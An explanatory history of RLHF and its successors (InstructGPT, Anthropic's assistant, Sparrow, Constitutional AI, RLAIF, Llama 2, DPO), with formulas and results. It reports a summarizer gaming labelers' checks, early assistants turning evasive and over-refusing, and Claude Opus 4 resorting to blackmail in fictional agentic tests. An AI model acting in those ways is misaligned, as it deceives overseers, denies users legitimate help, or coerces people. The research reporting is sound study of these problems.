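# How OpenAI's Early Work on Human Feedback Shaped Other AI Labs

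## The training recipe in OpenAI's papers, 2017–2022

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second network learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the model is trained to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, developed the version that modern chatbot training is based on, at first with researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Other companies then adopted it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 among the models trained with RLHF, and describes the method as now one part of a longer series of training stages called post-training.

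A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. This makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily at doing what a user asks. Developers can train it further to imitate example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning, but someone has to write the examples, and the training penalizes a harmless synonym much as it penalizes an invented fact. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Nobody knows how to write a formula that gives high rewards to good summaries or good advice, so RLHF learns the reward from human feedback.

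### Learning a reward from comparisons

The first paper in the series, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), used simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. The researchers wanted to train behavior that a person can recognize when it goes well but cannot easily demonstrate or define. Deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for a person to watch and score, so they used a model trained on human feedback to score the system's behavior.

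The setup has three parts: a policy, a person and a reward model. The policy is the model being trained to choose actions. The person sees pairs of clips of the policy's behavior, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or declines to compare them. The reward model is a network that learns from these comparisons to score behavior, and the policy trains to maximize that score. Judging and training happen at the same time, so the person keeps comparing clips of the policy's current behavior and the reward model keeps learning from the new comparisons.

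The reward model has to produce numbers, while people supply only choices. A formula connects the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the total scores of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring option about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, and chess ratings work on the same principle. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

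On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human queries nearly matched reinforcement learning that had access to the task's true reward. Contractors gave the feedback on six of these tasks, and an author gave it on the other two. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 queries, the policy learned a good deal on most of the seven games, but on Q*bert it never got past the first level. Each experiment with real human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers also used 900 queries, answered in under an hour, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a behavior for which they had no reward function.

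When the team collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, results were worse, sometimes bizarrely so. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and the policy had moved on to behavior that no one had judged. Every later version of the recipe has had to deal with this problem.

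"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind that built on earlier research. Of its six authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg listed DeepMind as their affiliation, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei listed OpenAI, and Tom Brown listed only a Gmail address. Learning from human ratings and rankings was already an established line of research. Lambert traces it back to TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions to train a reward model, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. The contribution they claimed was scaling the approach up to deep networks and much more complex behavior. They also made it cheap. They estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about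 $25 for the computing.

### Moving to language models

Two years later, an all-OpenAI team applied the method to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The prompt replaced the situation in the game, and the response replaced the behavior. Labelers saw four responses to each prompt and chose the best. The reward model started as a copy of the language model, because judging text requires understanding it, and gave each complete response a single score.

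Text brought a new difficulty. A robot's policy starts from nothing, but a pretrained language model already writes fluent English, and reinforcement learning can wreck that. When the team trained a policy for positive sentiment with no safeguard, it produced strings of upbeat fragments such as "Love this ride instantly". The safeguard is the KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from:

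R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a response, π and ρ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model, respectively, assign to it, and β sets the size of the penalty for the difference between π and ρ. The team used β = 0.1 for news summaries. With that value, suppose a response scores 2.0 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write it. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the final reward is 1.7. If a second response scores 2.2 but the policy is 20,000 times as likely as the starting model to write it, the logarithm is about 9.9 and the penalty is 0.99. Its final reward is only 1.21, lower than the first response's, despite its higher score.

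The average of log(π/ρ) over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which gives the penalty its name. Besides keeping the text coherent, the penalty preserves some variety in the responses and keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues credited the idea to Natasha Jaques and coauthors, who had used it in 2017 and 2019. They also noted that the best possible policy under this reward has an exact formula. The probability of each response is its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute this directly over all possible responses, so reinforcement learning is used to approximate it.

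For that step the team chose proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and coauthors had introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Christiano and colleagues had used two other algorithms. In PPO the policy writes a batch of responses, and another network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. The gap between what came and what the value function predicted is the advantage, written A. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. To keep any one update from going too far, PPO looks at the ratio between a token's new and old probability and, in the form given by *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), maximizes the average of

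min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

With ε at 0.2, for example, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% doesn't improve the objective any further. Clipping discourages large changes from the policy as it was just before the update, while the KL penalty discourages drift from the original model over all the updates so far.

The method needed little data for simple matters of style. Labelers preferred story continuations from a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement.

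Summarization went less well. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the team called the resulting policy a "smart copier". It skipped irrelevant opening remarks and copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, which the team found worrying. The same labelers slightly preferred a baseline that copied the source's first three sentences over the policy's summaries.

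The labelers' instructions partly explain their preference for copied text. They were told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually true. Ziegler and colleagues found that 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model were accurate, against 19 of 30 from a model that had only imitated human summaries. But this does not explain why labelers ranked copied text above good human summaries. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying because it is a quick way to confirm accuracy. If so, the policy had learned to pass that quick check, and its high preference scores measured success at the wrong task. The researchers put much of the blame on the online setup, in which labels fed into training almost immediately and poor labeling could go undetected until a run was over.

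A bug from the same project shows how much the result depends on the reward. A code change flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, which the flipped reward now favored, so overnight the model learned to write only explicit text, still in natural English.

### Better judgements, better summaries

In the 2019 project, researchers and labelers had picked the same response out of four less than half the time. To improve the labeling, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, sent comparisons to labelers in large batches and retrained their models between batches, which left time to check quality. They also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often labelers and researchers agreed. Labelers agreed with researchers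 77% of the time, about the same as the 73% rate at which researchers agreed with one another.

The rest of the design is close to what became standard. The team started with GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labelers then compared summaries two at a time, so the researchers could apply the preference formula directly. The researchers trained the reward model on the resulting 64,832 comparisons and trained the policy using PPO with a KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues released the comparisons publicly.

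Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. A larger RLHF model did better still, and both RLHF models could summarize news articles without any training on news. Part of their advantage came from writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about 5 percentage points, but labelers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

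This is much stronger evidence than the 2019 result, because the researchers had grounds to trust the judges. It doesn't establish whether comparisons were the best use of the money. Collecting the data took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the researchers could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality written summaries and test how well a model would do by imitating them. They also found that optimizing the policy too strongly against the reward model eventually made summaries worse, an early observation of overoptimization.

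### From summaries to instructions

Up to this point each model had one narrow job. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same procedure to whatever customers asked of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. They called the result InstructGPT and stated plainly that their method follows the 2019 and 2020 papers. About 40 contractors did the labeling. Training had three steps:

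1. Contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. This used about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is efficient, because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons.
3. PPO trained the model from step 1 to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from where it started. This used about 31,000 prompts from customers and needed no new human labels.

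Lambert calls this the canonical three-stage recipe, and it is the form in which most people now learn the method.

Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They also preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model that had only been through step 1, so steps 2 and 3, the reward model and reinforcement learning, added a good deal beyond imitation. The final training run took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

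These judgments came mostly from people OpenAI had selected and instructed. Ouyang and colleagues also checked with contractors who had produced none of the training data, and found that these contractors had similar preferences. Results on other measures were more mixed. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text (21% against 41%). It also produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but did no better on tests of social bias. In most cases it followed harmful instructions, because labelers had put helpfulness first during training.

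RLHF also lowered the model's performance on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. OpenAI's researchers called this an "alignment tax" and worried that a high one would tempt developers to use the model without RLHF. They removed most of the losses by changing step 3 so that each update also rewarded the policy for predicting text from GPT-3's training data. This did not reduce labelers' preference for the model, though it still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Raising the KL penalty instead did not solve the problem.

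Amanda Askell, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, had moved to Anthropic by the time it came out. In its announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) described the training as the InstructGPT method with small changes to the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model and fine-tuned the chatbot against it with PPO, repeating the process over several rounds. The announcement also listed known faults, including that ChatGPT wrote too much. OpenAI attributed this partly to overoptimization and partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

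## Who judges the answers: Anthropic's assistant, Sparrow and AI feedback

Several of the researchers behind OpenAI's papers also worked on the assistants that other companies built next. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, co-wrote the paper on Anthropic's first RLHF assistant, as did Amanda Askell, who had worked on InstructGPT. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on language models, is the last-named author on DeepMind's Sparrow paper. Both papers came out in 2022, within months of InstructGPT, and both kept OpenAI's combination of a reward model and reinforcement learning but changed the judging a good deal. Anthropic split the judgment into two questions and DeepMind split it into 23 rules. By the end of the year, Anthropic was using a language model for part of the judging.

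### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote that they followed the reinforcement learning approach of Stiennon and colleagues. They trained their largest policy, which had 52 billion parameters, using PPO with a KL penalty. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.001 and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points. By the preference formula, a difference of 0.1 points moves the predicted preference only from 50% to about 52.5%. The team suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

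Anthropic's team also dropped InstructGPT's first step, supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers. They started instead from a model trained to respond as if it had just read sample conversations with a good assistant. They considered this technique, called context distillation, much closer to prompting than to supervised training.

Workers recruited online chatted with the model. At each turn they saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. The team ran two separate tasks. In one, workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red teaming, they tried to provoke harmful behavior, such as help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The base dataset contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

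Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose them for how well they wrote rather than how accurately they labeled. Workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarization project. The researchers hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for the noise in the labels.

They also retrained their models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Reward models become less reliable at high scores, which the team saw when it trained two of them on separate halves of the data. It blamed a shortage of comparisons between very good responses. In each round, the team trained the best policy it could, had workers compare its replies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiments had already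 shown the need for fresh judgements.

To check that the improvement did not come simply from more data, the team trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only the base dataset, while the other used an even mixture of base data, data collected with rejection sampling and data from the weekly rounds. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

Anthropic's results on the alignment tax were more encouraging than OpenAI's. RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when given no examples in the prompt and scored about the same when given some. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could therefore be misleading.

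### How the assistant became evasive

A reward model trained mainly on one of Anthropic's two qualities did much worse than chance on the other. Random guessing would pick the better reply half the time, so the model had learned a pattern that led it to prefer the worse one. For example, it could have learned to prefer replies that do what the user asked, which are usually better when someone wants help with an essay but worse when someone wants help with a robbery. Training on both datasets together solved this problem, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the ratio between them.

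The policies had a further problem. Many of the early ones gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, for example recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the design of the red-teaming task:

1. Workers chose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. For training, the other reply counted as the better one.
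2. Because each conversation followed the worse reply, it tended to go downhill. After the opening turn, the data gave little idea of what a really good response to a harmful request would look like.
3. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid but not what to aim for. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very high harmlessness score.
4. To earn that score, the policy only had to recognize harmful requests, which is easier to learn than giving good help. Its harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness still had plenty of room to improve.

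The resulting model was hard to provoke but not very useful. The researchers wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advised other developers to have workers choose the better reply in red-teaming conversations too.

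Workers were also unreliable judges of fact. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with broken web links.

### Sparrow's rules and evidence

DeepMind's researchers tried to make both kinds of judgement easier. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a conversational question-answering system built from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the general question of whether a reply is harmful with 23 specific rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". A participant saw one rule, tried to get the model to break it, and reported whether it had. The researchers used these reports to train a rule model, which estimated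 the probability that a conversation broke a given rule. They trained a separate preference model on people's choices between replies. Meta later used two reward models as well, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

Asking raters narrower questions produced better data. When they judged conversations against specific harm rules, their agreement was 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With a single general rule against harmful statements, it was 0.37. The specific rules also made it easier to train a classifier. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, a classifier that considered each rule separately gave the higher risk to the one that broke the rule 85% of the time. A general safety classifier trained on the same data did so 77% of the time, less than the 81% that the rule-based classifier achieved with half the data.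 However, when participants tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered.

To answer factual questions, Sparrow could write a search query, send it to Google and base its reply on an excerpt from one of the results. Raters saw the excerpt beside the reply and judged whether the reply was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. They then chose among four replies, two with evidence and two without, so their choices also taught the preference model when evidence was worth showing.

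The team first trained Sparrow with supervised fine-tuning on replies that raters preferred and conversations that followed the rules. They then used reinforcement learning, where the reward was the sum of the preference score and the average rule score, with small additions for valid formatting and brevity and a KL penalty. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) instead of PPO. A2C is an older algorithm that also uses a value function but does not clip the updates. They tried a more elaborate algorithm and found no significant benefit. In use, Sparrow drafted eight replies, half of them with evidence, and showed the one with the highest combined score from the two reward models.

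Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. When it answered a factual question with evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. A web page can support a false claim, so this figure doesn't measure how many answers were true. In a check of 100 conversations, some of the researchers looked up the facts themselves and rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, though nobody in those conversations was trying to trick it.

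The team also varied the reward. Training on preference alone produced replies that people liked much more, but the policy also broke more rules. Adding the rule model or adding hostile conversations to the training prompts reduced violations, and doing both worked best. Anthropic had found the same conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Since it also appeared here, with different judges, rules and algorithms, it was not just a product of Anthropic's red-teaming task.

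Training improved Sparrow on some rules, but not on those about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. The researchers suggested several reasons: they had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being, search results sometimes backed up the bad answers, and many of the people choosing between replies had never seen the rules.

Some biases grew during training. The researchers scored the policy from −1 (every answer goes against a stereotype) to 1 (every answer reinforces one). On questions that did not supply enough information to answer, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. Much of the increase seems to have come from the policy becoming less likely to answer "I don't know". On a test of gendered assumptions about occupations, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. Rules like Sparrow's cannot easily catch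 this. A rater can see that one reply contains a stereotype, but not a pattern that shows up only across many conversations, such as a model rarely mentioning women when people ask about notable scientists.

Glaese and colleagues credited Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI for the cycle of collecting new judgements with each improved model. They borrowed Anthropic's division of good behavior into helpful, honest and harmless, but changed "honest" to "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. They also described their reinforcement learning as similar to Anthropic's.

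### Constitutional AI

In December 2022 Anthropic went further and used a language model to judge harmlessness. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles in plain English, the "constitution" of the title. Under one principle, the model had to pick the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers admitted that they had chosen the principles ad hoc, and contrasted them with Sparrow's carefully designed rules.

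The method starts with an assistant that Anthropic had already trained by RLHF to be helpful, using only human helpfulness judgements. Its first stage is supervised:

1. The assistant receives a prompt designed to provoke harm and answers it. Asked how to hack into a neighbor's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers' instructions ask it to criticize its answer under a principle drawn at random. It notes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal.
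3. It rewrites the answer to remove the problem, and now advises against the hacking.
4. The cycle of criticism and revision repeats, four times in all, with a new random principle each time.
5. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers that preserve its usefulness.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, asking directly for a revision worked about as well as asking for a criticism first. The researchers kept the criticisms partly because they made the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

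The second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model from the first stage writes two replies to a harmful prompt. The researchers show another language model both replies as options A and B, along with one randomly chosen principle, and record the probability it gives each option. If it gives A 70% and B 30%, those numbers become the label. These graded labels worked much better than recording only the winner. The researchers then train a reward model on the labels, and the rest is the same as in RLHF.

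When the team let the judge reason in writing before choosing, its probabilities were overconfident, close to 0% or 100%. The policy then learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped.

Constitutional AI still relied on human feedback. The AI replaced only the human labels that identified the less harmful reply. Anthropic trained the reward model on 182,831 AI judgements of harmlessness and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples that accompanied them and 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

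Workers found the resulting models less harmful than Anthropic's RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness, and almost never evasive. But some overtrained models became too harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

The instructions had changed too, so this was not a clean test of AI judges against human ones. In the older human data, workers had chosen the more harmless reply. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues now thought that this had rewarded evasion, in addition to the problem with picking the more harmful reply. In the new evaluation, they told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so the older RLHF model was judged by a standard that its training data had not reflected. Better instructions to human workers might have achieved some of the same improvement.

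### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), at Google and Google DeepMind, ran the more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took pairs of responses that people had already compared, from OpenAI's public summarization data and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and had PaLM 2 Large, one of Google's language models, compare the same pairs. Because the model's choice could depend on which response came first, they showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a policy from the same starting point, a much smaller version of PaLM 2 after supervised fine-tuning. Human evaluators ranked the policies' responses.

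| How often evaluators preferred the first policy | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two brought no improvement over human labels alone.

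Evaluators rated each response separately for harmlessness. They judged 88% of responses harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the starting model. The 12-point gap between the two trained models may be due as much to the human labels as to the quality of the AI judge, because those labels came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, whose shortcomings Anthropic had already described.

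Larger models were much better judges. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with human choices 78% of the time, about as often as people in OpenAI's project agreed with one another. The smallest version agreed only 63% of the time. But training on AI labels helped even when the judge was no larger than the model being trained. When the smallest version labelled the data for a policy of its own size, evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time.

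Lee and colleagues also tried doing without the reward model. During reinforcement learning, a language model rated each new response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of those ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives a 50% probability to 7 and 50% to 8, for example, the score is 7.5, which the researchers then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Using the judge's score directly avoids the problem of outdated reward models, which Anthropic had handled with weekly retraining. With the small model as judge, evaluators preferred this version's summaries to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time. In helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, yet evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time.

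### Claude's constitution in 2026

Anthropic has used Constitutional AI to train its Claude models since 2023. In January 2026 it replaced the original constitution, a list of separate principles, with a long document that explains the reasons for the behavior the company wants. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses this document to produce several kinds of training data, including conversations, responses that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings serve the same purpose as the AI comparisons of 2022, but AI now has a larger role because Claude writes much of the training material as well as judging it.

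*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the evasiveness of Anthropic's first assistant. It states that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" from Anthropic's point of view. It warns that a narrow rule of always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this would not serve the user, could teach Claude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The early models of 2022 had behaved much as if they were following that rule.

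Human feedback remained important even as constitutions drew attention. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that when the company trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment training used standard RLHF data from chats, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. This had been enough for chatbots but was not enough in fictional tests where the model acted as an agent. In one of these tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

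Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model learns more from examples that explain good choices than from examples that only show them. Training on responses in which the model declined to misbehave in similar scenarios cut misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote those responses to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. They achieved the same improvement with a much smaller dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice that fits the constitution. This part of the training is supervised, so the model imitates the responses and no reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning follows, and in Anthropic's tests the models that were better aligned at its start stayed better aligned throughout.

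## How the model is trained on those judgements: Llama 2-Chat and direct preference optimization

Once a reward model can score responses, developers use its scores to improve the policy. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with PPO, which takes a lot of computation and is hard to get right. The policy has to keep generating new responses throughout training, and the developer has to run as many as four networks: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value function. In 2023 Meta used a simpler procedure for most of this training and added PPO only at the end, while researchers at Stanford found a way to train the policy without reinforcement learning.

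### Llama 2-Chat

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters that anyone could download. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's training at length, partly because the developers of products such as ChatGPT and Claude had often kept theirs private. Meta's team drew explicitly on OpenAI's work, training its reward models with a loss that it described as consistent with InstructGPT's and following the reinforcement learning scheme of Stiennon and colleagues.

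The team began with supervised fine-tuning but stopped collecting examples at 27,540. By then the model's answers were often as good as those people wrote, so the team put more effort into comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different variants of the model, and chose one. They recorded whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Some annotators judged helpfulness and others safety, under separate guidelines. The team collected new comparisons every week, and before each round of training it gathered judgements on the latest model's responses, much as Anthropic had done.

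Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way. It added about 1.5 million from public datasets, including some 356,000 that OpenAI and Anthropic had released. The public data let the team train reward models before its own comparisons came in. The team later kept the public data in the mixture because it did no visible harm and might make the reward models harder to exploit. Meta used all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons to train its safety reward model, despite the faults Anthropic had described in them.

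Because helpfulness and safety can conflict, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. Its loss also made use of the annotators' four-point ratings:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same function that turns a difference in scores into a predicted preference. The margin m is larger when the annotator saw a larger difference between the two responses. Suppose the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 1, it is 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs that differed clearly.

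Even so, on Meta's own test data, the helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices only 63% of the time and the safety reward model 65%. Accuracy was much higher where annotators judged one response significantly better (81% for helpfulness and 94% for safety) and close to chance where they saw almost no difference (55% for both). Touvron and colleagues argued that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving Llama 2-Chat.

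For reinforcement learning, Meta had to combine the two scores into one reward. DeepMind had added Sparrow's scores together, but Meta let safety override helpfulness:

- If the prompt carries a tag marking it as likely to draw out unsafe answers, the reward is the safety score.
- If the safety score is below 0.15, the reward is again the safety score.
- In all other cases, the reward is the helpfulness score.

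A response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.1 therefore receives a reward of 0.1. The team then rescaled this reward and subtracted a KL penalty. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that fell below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. The tags on risky prompts gave some protection against the rest.

### Rejection sampling, then PPO

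Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the model. For the first four, it used only rejection sampling, not PPO. The 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best. Anthropic had used the same kind of selection, as Meta's researchers acknowledged, and Sparrow chose its replies to users in a similar way, but Meta also trained the model to imitate the selected answers. It trained the smaller models on these answers too, instead of having them sample their own.

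This is supervised fine-tuning on answers that the model generated and the reward model selected. It is simpler than PPO, and it explores more widely because it samples many answers to each prompt where PPO samples one. But the model generating those answers stays fixed for the whole round, while PPO updates the model after each batch, so later answers come from an improved model.

Rejection sampling also caused some forgetting. The team trained the third version only on answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, the team also trained on the best answers from all earlier rounds. The team reported that this solved the problem but gave no figures.

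After the fourth version, the team applied PPO to a model already trained with rejection sampling. Each PPO iteration took about 330 seconds on the largest model, so a run of 200 to 400 iterations would take roughly 18 to 37 hours.

Meta then compared the finished model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each. The 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, which is close to a draw. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, and raters judged only the last reply in a conversation. Raters also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across Meta's comparisons, where 1 is perfect, and was toward the low end for close contests like this one. The result is good evidence that another company could follow OpenAI's published method and produce a chatbot of similar helpfulness on everyday requests, but it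 does not show how much PPO added to rejection sampling.

### Deriving direct preference optimization

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the same objective as OpenAI's papers, which is to maximise the reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. They showed that a developer can pursue this objective without training a reward model or running reinforcement learning. As before, π is the probability that the policy gives to a response, ρ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward and β sets the size of the penalty. The derivation has four steps.

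1. Write down the best possible policy, π*, using the formula that Ziegler and colleagues had noted in 2019. For a response y, π*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The normalizer Z is the sum of ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible response to the prompt, and it is the part that nobody can compute in practice.
2. Solve for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z. Apart from Z, the reward now depends only on how much more likely the best policy is than the starting model to give that response.
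3. Compare two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. The preference formula uses only the difference between their rewards. Z is the same for both, so it cancels: r(A) − r(B) = β log(π*(A)/ρ(A)) − β log(π*(B)/ρ(B)).
4. Replace the unknown π* with the policy being trained, π, and adjust π to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The loss for each comparison is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/ρ(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/ρ(rejected))])

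This is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, with a log-ratio in place of the reward. The policy is therefore its own reward model, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

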